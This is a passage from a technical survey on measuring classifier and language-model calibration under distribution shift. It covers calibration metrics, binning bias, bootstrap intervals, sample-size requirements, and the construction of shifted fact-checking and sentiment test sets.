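The first factor is the retriever's confidence and the second is the reader's. Suppose the retrieved sentences have a 60% chance of being the relevant ones, and "supported" has a probability of 0.95 if they are and 0.40 otherwise. The system's confidence should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73, but the reader's confidence alone is 0.95. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute such overconfidence to training readers mostly on relevant evidence. In one of their *FEVER* examples, the reader assigns high confidence to a verdict based on sentences unrelated to the claim.

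They compared three ways to apply temperature scaling: to the reader alone, to retriever and reader separately, and to both together with the correctness of the final answer as the goal. They also tested two question-answering systems, one that copies its answer from a passage and one that generates it. The table shows the ECE.

| Task | Unadjusted | Reader only | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
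| Fact checking (*FEVER*) | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.164 | 0.012 |
| Question answering, copied answer | 0.371 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.029 |
| Question answering, generated answer | 0.551 | 0.473 | 0.335 | 0.038 |

Multiplying two separately adjusted scores made the fact checker worse than no adjustment. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to a difference in goals, because a retriever's success at finding the marked evidence is not the same as the system's success at answering correctly. An unadjusted retriever score can also be misleading. When asked how many episodes one television series had, their retriever returned a passage about a different series with a confidence of 0.99.

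On *FEVER*, adjusting the retriever and reader together worked only slightly better than adjusting the reader alone. Retrieval was easy there. The top five sentences included the right evidence for 94% of claims, while in the other tasks the top ten passages did so for 77% of questions. If a fact checker is applied to recent news or specialist topics instead of Wikipedia claims, its retrieval will probably also get worse, and a confidence score from the reader alone cannot reflect that change.

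## Choosing the measure and the number of test cases

A test under distribution shift produces confidence scores for the source and target data, along with a record of which answers were right. The chosen measure determines which differences between the two sets of results are visible, and there must be enough test cases to distinguish those differences from chance. Estimating calibration usually takes many more cases than estimating accuracy.

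### Five measures on one example

Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If bin k, one of the confidence groups behind the ECE, holds nₖ of the n answers, with accuracy accₖ and average confidence confₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ · ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − cᵢ) ]

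Both also exist in versions that score the probabilities of all labels, and those give different numbers. In the AUROC, a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

The fifth measure is for selective classification, in which the system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold t and rejects the other cases. It needs two numbers:

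accuracy above t = (right answers with cᵢ ≥ t) / (all answers with cᵢ ≥ t)

admitted share = (all answers with cᵢ ≥ t) / n

Suppose a fact checker gives 60 of 100 source claims a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 of them right. It gives the other 40 claims 0.70 and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the two groups is 0.90 and 0.60, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

Brier score = (54 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95² + 24 × 0.30² + 16 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.156

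On 100 target claims, the classifier gives the same two scores as often as it did on the source, but only 42 of the 60 answers with the higher score and 20 of the 40 with the lower score are right. The ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23 and the Brier score to 0.280. The table also shows the other measures, along with results for a program that ignores the claim and always reports 0.78, the overall share of right answers on the source.

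| Measure | Checker, source | Checker, target | Always 0.78, source | Always 0.78, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.280 | 0.172 | 0.261 |
| Log loss | 0.486 | 0.873 | 0.527 | 0.729 |
| AUROC | 0.710 | 0.602 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy above 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | no answers | no answers |
| Admitted share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The constant score has an ECE of zero on the source, although it is useless. On the target, it beats the checker on ECE, Brier score and log loss. The checker's scores are still informative there, because they separate claims on which its accuracy is 70% from claims on which it is 50%. If those scores were corrected to 0.70 and 0.50, the checker's Brier score would be 0.226, better than the 0.236 of the best constant score, 0.62.

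The Brier score depends on both calibration and the difficulty of the data, so a higher score on the target is not in itself evidence of worse calibration. The score is the sum of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy and a remainder that no correction of the two scores could remove. The first part rises from 0.006 on the source to 0.054 on the target, and the remainder rises from 0.150 to 0.226. Most of the total rise (0.076 of 0.124) would therefore have happened even if confidence had fallen exactly in line with accuracy.

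Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. The loss for a wrong answer is 1.2 at a confidence of 0.70, 3.0 at 0.95, and infinite at 1, so testers keep the scores a small distance from 0 and 1. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses a distance of 10⁻¹², at which one wrong answer gives a loss of 27.6 and adds 0.28 to the average over 100 answers. For language models whose scores are nearly all close to 1, the result can depend mostly on a few errors and on the distance chosen.

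AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect overconfidence. Accuracy above a threshold excludes every rejected case, and it can be very high when the admitted share is tiny. The admitted share alone is not enough to detect a shift. In the example, it stays at 0.60 while accuracy above the threshold falls by 20 points.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, show that ECE can also penalise a useful score. A score of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one separates the two perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25. They propose a measure of usefulness instead, called EURO, which requires a statement of how bad a wrong answer is. If u is the weight on rejecting a wrong answer and 1 − u the weight on accepting a right one, the system should accept answers with confidence above u, and

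EURO(u) = [ (1 − u) · right answers accepted + u · wrong answers rejected ] / [ (1 − u) · all right answers + u · all wrong answers ]

With u = 0.9, the fact checker scores 0.72 on the source, the same as if it rejected everything, because its accuracy above the threshold is exactly 0.90. On the target it scores 0.55, while rejecting everything would score 0.85, so using the checker at this threshold would do more harm than good. In Subramani and colleagues' tests on tool calling, the confidence methods with the lowest calibration error (0.02) had an average EURO of 0.78 over all values of u, while another method with an error of 0.07 reached 0.87.

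No single measure is enough. ECE or a reliability diagram shows whether confidence matches accuracy, and AUROC shows whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. For a newsroom that uses a confidence threshold to decide what to publish, accuracy above that threshold is closest to what it needs to know.

### Bins and small samples

With a finite test set, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero. By chance, accuracy in each bin lands a little above or below confidence, and the absolute value turns both into error. For a bin of nₖ answers with true accuracy p, the average chance gap is about

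0.8 · √( p(1 − p) / nₖ )

With p near 0.8 and 200 answers in ten equal bins, this comes to 0.07, the same as the source ECE in the example above. With 2,000 answers it is 0.02. A tester who compares 2,000 source cases with 200 target cases could see the ECE rise by 0.05 when nothing has changed. The simplest protection is to use the same number of cases and the same bins for source and target.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias using simulated data, for which the true error was known. The data resembled the output of ten image classifiers. The bias was largest for well-calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers, often called adaptive bins, gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Neural network scores tend to cluster near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave too few in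 the others.

Another remedy is to subtract the expected effect of chance. For squared gaps, the corrected value for a bin is

(accₖ − confₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

when all answers in the bin have the same confidence. In the fact-checking example, the square root of the average squared gap falls from 0.074 to 0.046 on the source, but only from 0.231 to 0.221 on the target. The uncorrected numbers therefore understate the difference between them. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a corrected estimate can come out slightly negative on small samples. That is not a mistake in the calculation, and it usually means the error is too small to measure.

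Roelofs and colleagues also propose a "sweep", which increases the number of equal-sized bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. For seven of the ten classifiers, choosing a recalibration method by the sweep gave the same result as choosing by their best estimate of the true error, compared with three for ordinary ECE. But the sweep assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which they justify for test data without a shift. This assumption may fail on a target distribution, so the subtraction method is safer there.

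Smoothing addresses a different problem, the sensitivity of ECE to tiny changes in the scores. If half the answers are right, and the right ones score 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499, every score is within 0.001 of a perfectly calibrated 0.5. But the ECE is about 0.5 if a bin boundary falls at 0.5, and 0 if both scores share a bin. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that such jumps can occur however close the scores are to calibrated ones. Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over answers with nearby scores, using a range determined by the data. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but a constant score at the base rate still gets a perfect result. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends that testers who keep ordinary bins add the bin width to the ECE. With ten equal-width bins that adds 0.1, which would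 be much larger than most of the differences in this field.

Language-model studies show the effect of sample size too. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets from 771 test sentences about gender bias. The ECE averaged 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) with 50 sentences and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) with 500. The standard deviation for 500 sentences is somewhat too small, because subsets that large share most of their sentences. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) had 40 to 50 usable answers per condition. In one condition, the ECE was 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs, so it was indistinguishable from the 0.044 of another condition.

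Other choices in the software can matter as much as the bins. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that the ECE changed by 0.149 on average depending on whether the answer's probability was divided by the total for all options. The same audit first scored step-by-step answers with a rule that looked for the option letter at the start of the response or of its last line. Measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.10–0.20, and a better scoring rule recovered most of the loss. If a target set draws out longer answers, a scoring fault like this looks the same as a severe distribution shift.

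### Intervals for the difference between source and target

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result could vary with the choice of test cases. For a difference between source and target, the tester

1. draws as many cases as there are from the source set, with replacement, and does the same separately for the target set;
2. computes the measure on each draw and subtracts one from the other;
3. repeats this at least 1,000 times;
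4. takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the 95% interval.

In the fact-checking example, the ECE rose by 0.16. With 100 cases in each set, a normal approximation gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.28. The rise is probably real, but it could be small or very large. Four times as many cases would halve the width of the interval.

If the target set consists of altered versions of the source questions, each draw should take both versions of a question together. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses paired draws to compare two confidence scores on the same questions. Pairing usually narrows the interval, since a hard question tends to be hard in both versions. If several claims come from one Wikipedia page, they are not independent, so it is better to draw whole pages.

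According to *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024), a recalibration adjustment fitted on a separate calibration set counts as part of the system and stays fixed across draws. An adjustment fitted on the test data needs refitting in every draw, or the interval will leave out part of the uncertainty.

The bootstrap is less trustworthy when the calibration error is small. In simulations, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error less often than they should, especially for nearly calibrated models. The error cannot be negative, and its estimate follows a different distribution when the true error is zero than when it is positive. Their alternative interval starts from the corrected estimate described above and includes zero whenever that estimate is small enough. A bootstrap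 interval is therefore reasonable evidence that a target ECE of 0.23 is worse than a source ECE of 0.07, but poor evidence that the source classifier is calibrated.

Two measures can also give opposite results when both intervals exclude zero. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* compared the average score over several prompts with the score from the best single prompt. For one model, averaging clearly improved the log loss but worsened the ECE by 0.030 (interval 0.006 to 0.055), so it is best to choose the main measure before seeing the results.

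### Accuracy for each class

A good average can hide a class on which the classifier fails. There is a clear case in the results of *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, where a softmax classifier built on the language model Phi-3.5 judged 245 statements and answered only at a confidence of 0.95 or more. It admitted about 100 of them, and the rounded rates in the paper correspond to these counts:

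| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 true statements | 79 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 20 false statements | 12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Share right | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 overall |

The classifier called most of the admitted false statements true, so it fails at a fact checker's main job. This fault is visible when the results are split by true class, but not from the other measures. Overall accuracy is 0.87, which is below the promised 0.95 but not disastrous, and the two verdicts look about equally reliable.

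Accuracy by predicted class measures how often a claim marked "true" is true, which is what a reader of the verdict needs to know. Accuracy by true class measures how often the classifier is right about each kind of claim. It does not change under pure label shift, so it is useful for predicting how reliable the verdicts will be when the mix of true and false claims is different. With 80 false statements among those admitted instead of 20, for example, the verdict "true" would have been right 62% of the time instead of 87%.

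### How many cases

The same study also tested a method that answered only 29 of the 245 statements, or 12%, and got all of them right. An observed accuracy of 100% on 29 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true accuracy were a, the chance of 29 right answers in a row would be a²⁹. This chance is 5% at a = 0.90, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy is about 90%. To show an accuracy of 95% with no errors, n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 59 cases. Errors raise the requirement quickly:

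| Errors among admitted answers | Answers needed to show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers count admitted answers, not test cases. If 12% of answers are admitted, getting 59 admitted answers takes about 500 test cases. If the answer key wrongly marks one correct answer as an error, the number of cases needed rises to nearly 800.

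The requirement also applies to each class separately. All 29 statements in the example were true, so the result gives no evidence about how the method treats false statements. Even if the method admitted both classes equally often, showing 95% for each would take about 1,000 cases. The arithmetic also assumes that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. Someone who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the one without errors has no such guarantee.

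Measuring calibration error requires even larger samples. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. A target set of 500 cases can therefore support a claim about accuracy above a threshold and reveal severe overconfidence, but it is too small to show which of two remedies is better if their ECEs are 0.03 and 0.05. Many comparisons in this field involve similarly small differences.

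### Confidence when the wording changes

All the measures so far take one prompt and one answer per question. In January 2026, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, examined what happens to confidence when the wording changes. They proposed three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence in the same answer across prompts with the same meaning, averaged over questions.
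- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation across answers with the same meaning, such as "ovary" and "the ovary", again averaged over questions.
- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. It is the average absolute value of that excess.

A simulation shows why the third measure, sensitivity, is needed. Each question had a random difficulty and ten generated answers, some right and some wrong. A score based only on the question's difficulty, and so the same for all ten answers, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would pass almost any calibration test, but its sensitivity was zero, so it could not help choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

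Xia and colleagues tested five confidence methods on nine language models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. They worded the request for an answer in ten ways. For stated confidence, they also worded the request for a number or phrase in seven ways. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct and which had the same meaning. The table gives averages over the models.

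| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.280 | 0.729 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 |
| Token probability, rescaled on labelled data | 0.162 | 0.766 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 |
| Stated confidence | 0.384 | 0.629 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.256 | 0.774 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 |
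| Random numbers | 0.262 | 0.489 | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 |

The trained classifier had the best calibration and P(True) the best ranking, but the classifier's scores changed little when the answer changed, and P(True) scores shifted with changes in the prompt that should not matter. For one GPT-4o answer, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across ten prompts, and stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven prompts. Stated confidence was least robust in the smallest model, OLMo-7B, where its robustness of 0.751 was barely better than that of random numbers. An ECE measured with a single prompt can therefore depend partly on how that prompt happened to be worded, particularly for stated confidence in small models.

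The new measures also have weaknesses. They are in units of confidence, so a method whose scores all fall in a narrow range automatically rates higher on robustness and stability and lower on sensitivity. This probably explains much of the result for rescaled probabilities, which lay between 0.62 and 0.70 for every answer to one GPT-4o question. Random variation also counts as sensitivity to meaning, so random numbers score higher on that measure than three of the real methods. The study left out agreement among repeated samples, which did well in two of the larger comparisons above.

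All three measures are practical for tests under shift because a tester can compute them without knowing which answers are right. To measure robustness on unlabelled target data, the tester asks for confidence in the same verdict with several prompts. To measure a fact checker's sensitivity, the tester asks for confidence in "supported" and then in "refuted" for the same claim. If both get 0.9, at least one of the scores is wrong.

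## Building shifted test sets for fact checking and sentiment

Measuring calibration under shift requires a labelled test set from a target distribution. Test data collected from a new source is realistic, but it usually differs from the original data in several ways at once. Altering the original examples can isolate a single change, but it may produce text that nobody would write or labels that are hard to justify.

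Most of the studies below measured accuracy, not calibration. Their results are still relevant because a calibrated classifier that loses accuracy becomes overconfident unless its average confidence falls by at least as much.

### Two tasks called fact checking

In FEVER, the classifier receives a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and the label describes how the two are related. In a second task, also called fact checking, the classifier receives only a statement and must judge it from what a language model learned in training. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a widely used dataset for the second task in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, because they needed sentences that are clearly true or false without any passage.

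The same event can cause different kinds of shift in fact checking with evidence and fact checking from the claim alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until Simona Halep won in July 2019. When the input includes evidence, the claim paired with the updated Wikipedia page is a new input, whose correct label is "refuted" at any date. This is covariate shift. When the input is the claim alone, the correct label for the same input has changed, which is concept shift. A classifier that reads the evidence can handle new facts, but one that answers from memory has no information about events after its training. Results on the two tasks should therefore not be averaged together.

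### Removing clues from FEVER's claims

Many FEVER claims contain wording that predicts their label. The people who wrote the false claims often added a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set are in claims labeled "refuted". Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the claims without any evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy on three balanced labels, where guessing gives 33.3%. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a newer network reached 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the undecidable claims, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%. The same clues occur in FEVER's development set, so a classifier can be accurate and calibrated there while hardly using the evidence.

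The symmetric test set removes the clues. For each original pair of claim and evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair that states the opposite fact but has the same label. Crossing the two pairs gives two more, with the opposite label. One of their originals concerns the television network Telemundo:

| | Evidence: it is a Spanish-language network | Evidence: it is an English-language network |
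|---|---|---|
| Claim: it is an English-language network | refuted (original) | supported |
| Claim: it is a Spanish-language network | supported | refuted |

Each claim now appears once as supported and once as refuted, as does each piece of evidence, so the wording of either one alone doesn't help predict the label. Topics and vocabulary stay close to those of FEVER. The full set has 956 pairs, made from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals, and leaves out "not enough information". Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Because of the other 6%, a classifier that is really right 99% of the time could appear several points overconfident.

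BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. The accuracy of NSMN, the leading FEVER system at the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. If BERT's average confidence had stayed at 0.86, its ECE on the new pairs would have been at least 0.28. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) repeated the BERT test and found a similar fall, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

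NSMN's 58.7% accuracy should be compared with one in three, not the 50% of a coin toss, because Schuster and colleagues chose originals that NSMN had classified correctly and reported accuracy only on the three pairs generated from each. A classifier that ignores the evidence but gets the original right must get the same claim wrong when the evidence changes, and it gets one of the two pairs with the new claim right. NSMN scored well above that, so it was evidently using the evidence some of the time. Including the originals would have raised its accuracy to about 69% because it had already classified them all correctly. Testers should therefore state which pairs they used and which version of the set, since *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) lists two.

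Besides changing the clues, the symmetric set includes some evidence that is false about the real world, such as a passage saying that the basketball player Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers. A large language model may answer from facts learned in training instead of from the passage. Its errors then have a different cause from those of a classifier that learned to associate "did not" with "refuted".

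### Pairs from Wikipedia revisions

Real edits to Wikipedia supply a less artificial version of the same contrast. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset in four steps:

1. They collected about 200 million revisions of much-viewed Wikipedia articles, articles linked from those, articles used in FEVER and articles on COVID-19.
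2. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve a change of fact.
3. Annotators read them and kept the 107,056 that did, about a third.
4. Other annotators wrote two claims for each revision where possible, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new.

For instance, one edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports a claim of fewer than 5 million sales, and the new one refutes it. The annotators avoided copying exact values from the evidence so that word overlap would not reveal the label. The researchers checked random samples of the claims each week and asked for corrections.

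This gave 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Another 163,180 came from editing FEVER's evidence by hand, as in the symmetric set. All pairs from one article are in the same split. The original test split has 55,197 pairs, but *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026), which fitted a confidence adjustment on VitaminC and tested it on FEVER, used a public copy with 47,929.

A small ALBERT classifier trained on FEVER scored 95.1% on FEVER and 54.8% on VitaminC's real revisions. VitaminC is also harder, so the shift explains only part of this 40-point difference. The same network trained on VitaminC scored 86.2% on it. By that comparison, about 9 points come from difficulty and 31 from training on FEVER instead of VitaminC. Few studies of shifted sets include this control, although it only requires labelled target data for training.

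The FEVER-trained classifier scored 54.8% on the real test pairs, only 4.8 points more than it would have scored by answering "supported" every time. Of these pairs, 50% are supported, 29% refuted and 21% undecidable. The classifier scored 79.2% on the hand-edited pairs, but those include no undecidable cases, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

A better way to test whether a classifier uses the evidence is to change the evidence and measure how often the verdict changes. On contrasting versions of FEVER's evidence, the FEVER-trained classifier changed its verdict for 56% of claims. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than a point. The same pairs can also test confidence. If the classifier gives the same verdict for both sentences in a pair, with 0.95 confidence each time, one of those answers is wrong, so its accuracy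 on the pair is 50% and its average confidence is 45 points too high.

### Changing the numbers in a claim

Newer models also have trouble with small factual changes, though how much depends on the labels. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, October 2026) edits claims from QuanTemp and leaves the evidence unchanged. QuanTemp is a collection of real claims with numbers, and its test split has 264 true and 615 false claims. The paper uses six kinds of edit, including writing digits as words, giving a range, substituting a random number and masking the number with "#" signs. Some edits preserve the value, so a true claim stays true, while others change it and make the claim false. Every edited version of a false claim keeps the label "false".

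After training on unedited claims, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters recognised 95.8% of the true claims but rejected only 8.7% of those that an edit had made false. It had learned to confirm plausible claims without comparing the numbers. When Aarnes and Setty trained it on a mixture of edited and unedited claims, it rejected 97.7% of these false claims.

Without special training, GPT-5.4 Pro correctly classified 74% of the true claims that had been altered to make them false. It did worst on masked claims, at 17%, but the "false" label is doubtful for these. If the evidence gives an unemployment rate of 3.5% and the claim is that the rate fell to "####", the claim doesn't contradict the evidence. Under FEVER's labels, this would be "not enough information", but this version of QuanTemp has only "true" and "false". Without the masked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy would be about 87%.

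Some labels for ranges may also be wrong, because a range around a false number can include the true one. For example, if a claim says 6% and the true value is 3.5%, replacing 6% with a range of 3% to 7% makes the claim true. Such labels may partly explain why ranges caused the largest drops in accuracy on false claims for many of the models.

Accuracy on edited claims can also overstate a model's performance. GPT-5.4 Pro called 22% of the true claims false before they were edited. If it gives the same verdict after the edit makes the claim false, the answer counts as correct. Scoring the two versions together avoids this, because a model that gives both the same verdict gets one right and one wrong.

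Aarnes and Setty did score pairs when they tested their models on numerical revisions from VitaminC. The untrained Qwen3 model got both versions right in 84% of 5,227 pairs. The model that had done well on edited claims got both right in only 54%, and gave the same verdict to both versions in roughly 45%, according to its published error rates. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as evidence for "more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the edited claims but not for inequalities. Training on both datasets together fixed both problems, with 97% of pairs right. A remedy that works on one constructed shift therefore needs testing on at least one other, preferably one built differently.

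### New topics and languages

Climate and science claims change the topic without artificial edits. The CLIMATE-FEVER dataset pairs climate claims from the web with sentences from Wikipedia, so the topic and style of the claims change but the source of the evidence does not. SciFact takes its claims from scientific papers and its evidence from research abstracts, so the source of the evidence changes too. Worse results on both sets would suggest that the change in claims is the cause, while worse results on SciFact alone would suggest that the change in evidence is. CLIMATE-FEVER also has a label for disputed claims, which FEVER lacks, so the tester must drop those claims or choose a rule for them before running the test.

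Transfer between existing datasets is generally poor. A larger ALBERT model trained only on VitaminC scored 76% on FEVER, 20 points lower than when trained on both datasets. Both use Wikipedia, so the gap suggests that how people wrote and selected the claims matters as much as the source of the evidence.

Aarnes and Setty tested a change of language with 2,633 Spanish claims and 13,827 edited versions of them. Training on edited English claims raised accuracy from 74% to 97% on true claims made false by an edit. Overall accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.4%, but 95.8% of the Spanish examples are false, so a model that always answered "false" would score 95.8%.

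Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the untrained model gave no readable verdict on about three quarters of those examples. The 74% is based on the remaining 175 out of 717. On AVeriTeC, a set of real English claims, the model gave no readable verdict for 37.5% of the examples. Aarnes and Setty excluded unreadable answers when calculating accuracy, which can make a model look better than it is, as with the dropped responses on MMLU-Pro. Reporting the share of unreadable answers separately for source and target is safer.

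### Statements judged from memory

Azaria and Mitchell built their statements mostly from tables of facts. A template combined an entry with one of its properties, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false statement, a program took the value from another row, which might give hydrogen an atomic number of 34. If the two rows had the same value, it picked another row. They used this method for cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites. Two people checked these and removed the 48 that either of them questioned. The full set has 6,084 statements.

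They used it to train a probe, a small network that takes a language model's internal values as input and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training on five topics and testing on the sixth is already a mild covariate shift, since the topic changes but the templates stay similar.

Another 245 statements create a larger shift. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), who repeated the work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, describe how the set was made. Azaria and Mitchell gave the language model OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the templated set and had it generate the next sentence. Three people independently checked the sentences against the facts, and Azaria and Mitchell discarded responses that were not factual claims. About half of the remaining statements are true. The task and labels are the same as before, but a language model wrote the sentences,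 and its mistakes are more plausible than random values from a table.

In the repeated experiment, the probe on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b did best on held-out topics, averaging 71% accuracy, but got only 60% on the 245 statements. A probe on layer 28 got 66% on the topics and 64% on the statements. Someone who chose between these layers using the templated topic data would have picked the one that did worse on the statements.

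The layer 28 results also show that a loss of calibration may not be visible from accuracy alone. When probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 separates true from false statements most accurately. For the generated statements, the best threshold was about 0.83, and using it instead of 0.5 raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. Most statements with scores between 0.5 and 0.83 must therefore have been false, although the probe rated them as more likely true than not.

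Classifiers on newer models lose accuracy too. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* trained classifiers on about 6,000 of the templated statements. The proposed classifier's accuracy on Phi-3.5 fell from 90% on the calibration set to 79% on the 245 statements, and on the larger Mixtral model it fell from 91% to 76%. An ordinary trained layer on Phi-3.5 got only 62% and labeled 80% of the statements true. Asking Phi-3.5 whether each statement was true, with no extra training, gave 83%, so training on the templates had made its verdicts worse. The study also compared calibration methods on this set, but 245 statements are few for that purpose, since even accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points.

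Servedio and colleagues propose a method that falls between templates and free text. They criticise the original false statements as often too easy, for example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Some properties also have few possible values (an element is a solid, a liquid or a gas), while others have many. Their method inserts every available value into the template and computes each sentence's perplexity under the language model, which is lower for sentences the model rates as more likely. It discards a fact if the true sentence is not among the most likely, since the model probably hasn't learned that fact. From the remaining facts it samples false sentences, favouring likely ones. The topics and templates stay the same, but the false statements become more believable. However, each language model gets its own test set, so a difference in results between two models may come from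 the different statements.

Negation is a simpler edit because it reverses the label without requiring anyone to look up a fact. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 1" is false, while the original is true. The topic and the fact stay fixed. A probe that ignores "not" would keep its prediction while the label changes, so 71% accuracy would become 29% at the same confidence. However, adding "not" to a false statement gives a true one that nobody would normally write, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 34". In sentences with "all" or "some", the position of "not" can also change the meaning. It is best to negate equal numbers of true and false statements so that "not" does not predict the label.

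### Film reviews, tweets and product reviews

For sentiment, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* used about 18,000 film reviews for training and calibration, and 1,583 more for testing. The shifted test set was 4,750 tweets from the SemEval-2017 competition, half positive and half negative after the study dropped the neutral class and balanced the other two. Topic, style and length all differed from the reviews, but the class balance and the meaning of the labels stayed the same.

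The table shows accuracy without any rejected cases. "Trained" means an extra layer trained on film reviews, and "prompted" means the model answered a question about the text. The last column gives results for reviews with their words in random order.

| Classifier | Film reviews | Tweets | Negative tweets | Positive tweets | Shuffled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
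| Phi-3.5, trained | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral, prompted | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mixtral, trained | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The trained layer on Phi-3.5 lost 37 points on tweets. The prompted models also lost accuracy, although they had not been trained on these film reviews. They labelled nearly all the negative tweets correctly, but also labelled about half or more of the positive ones negative. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it introduced every tweet with "Here is a movie review" and asked whether the sentiment of the review was positive. A model might answer no for a cheerful tweet about a football match because the tweet is not a film review. This test therefore changes the text and also makes the prompt inaccurate. Running it again with "Here is a tweet" would show how much each change contributes to the lost accuracy.

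A classifier with only two labels has no right answer for neutral tweets. Dropping these tweets makes the labels clearer but the test less realistic. If the deployed classifier will receive neutral tweets, the tester can keep them in a separate group and measure how many the classifier labels with high confidence.

The BOSS benchmark uses Amazon product reviews as its source and several other collections as targets, including SemEval tweets and sentences from film reviews. Testing on several targets shows whether a remedy works generally or only on one kind of text. BOSS keeps the neutral class, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

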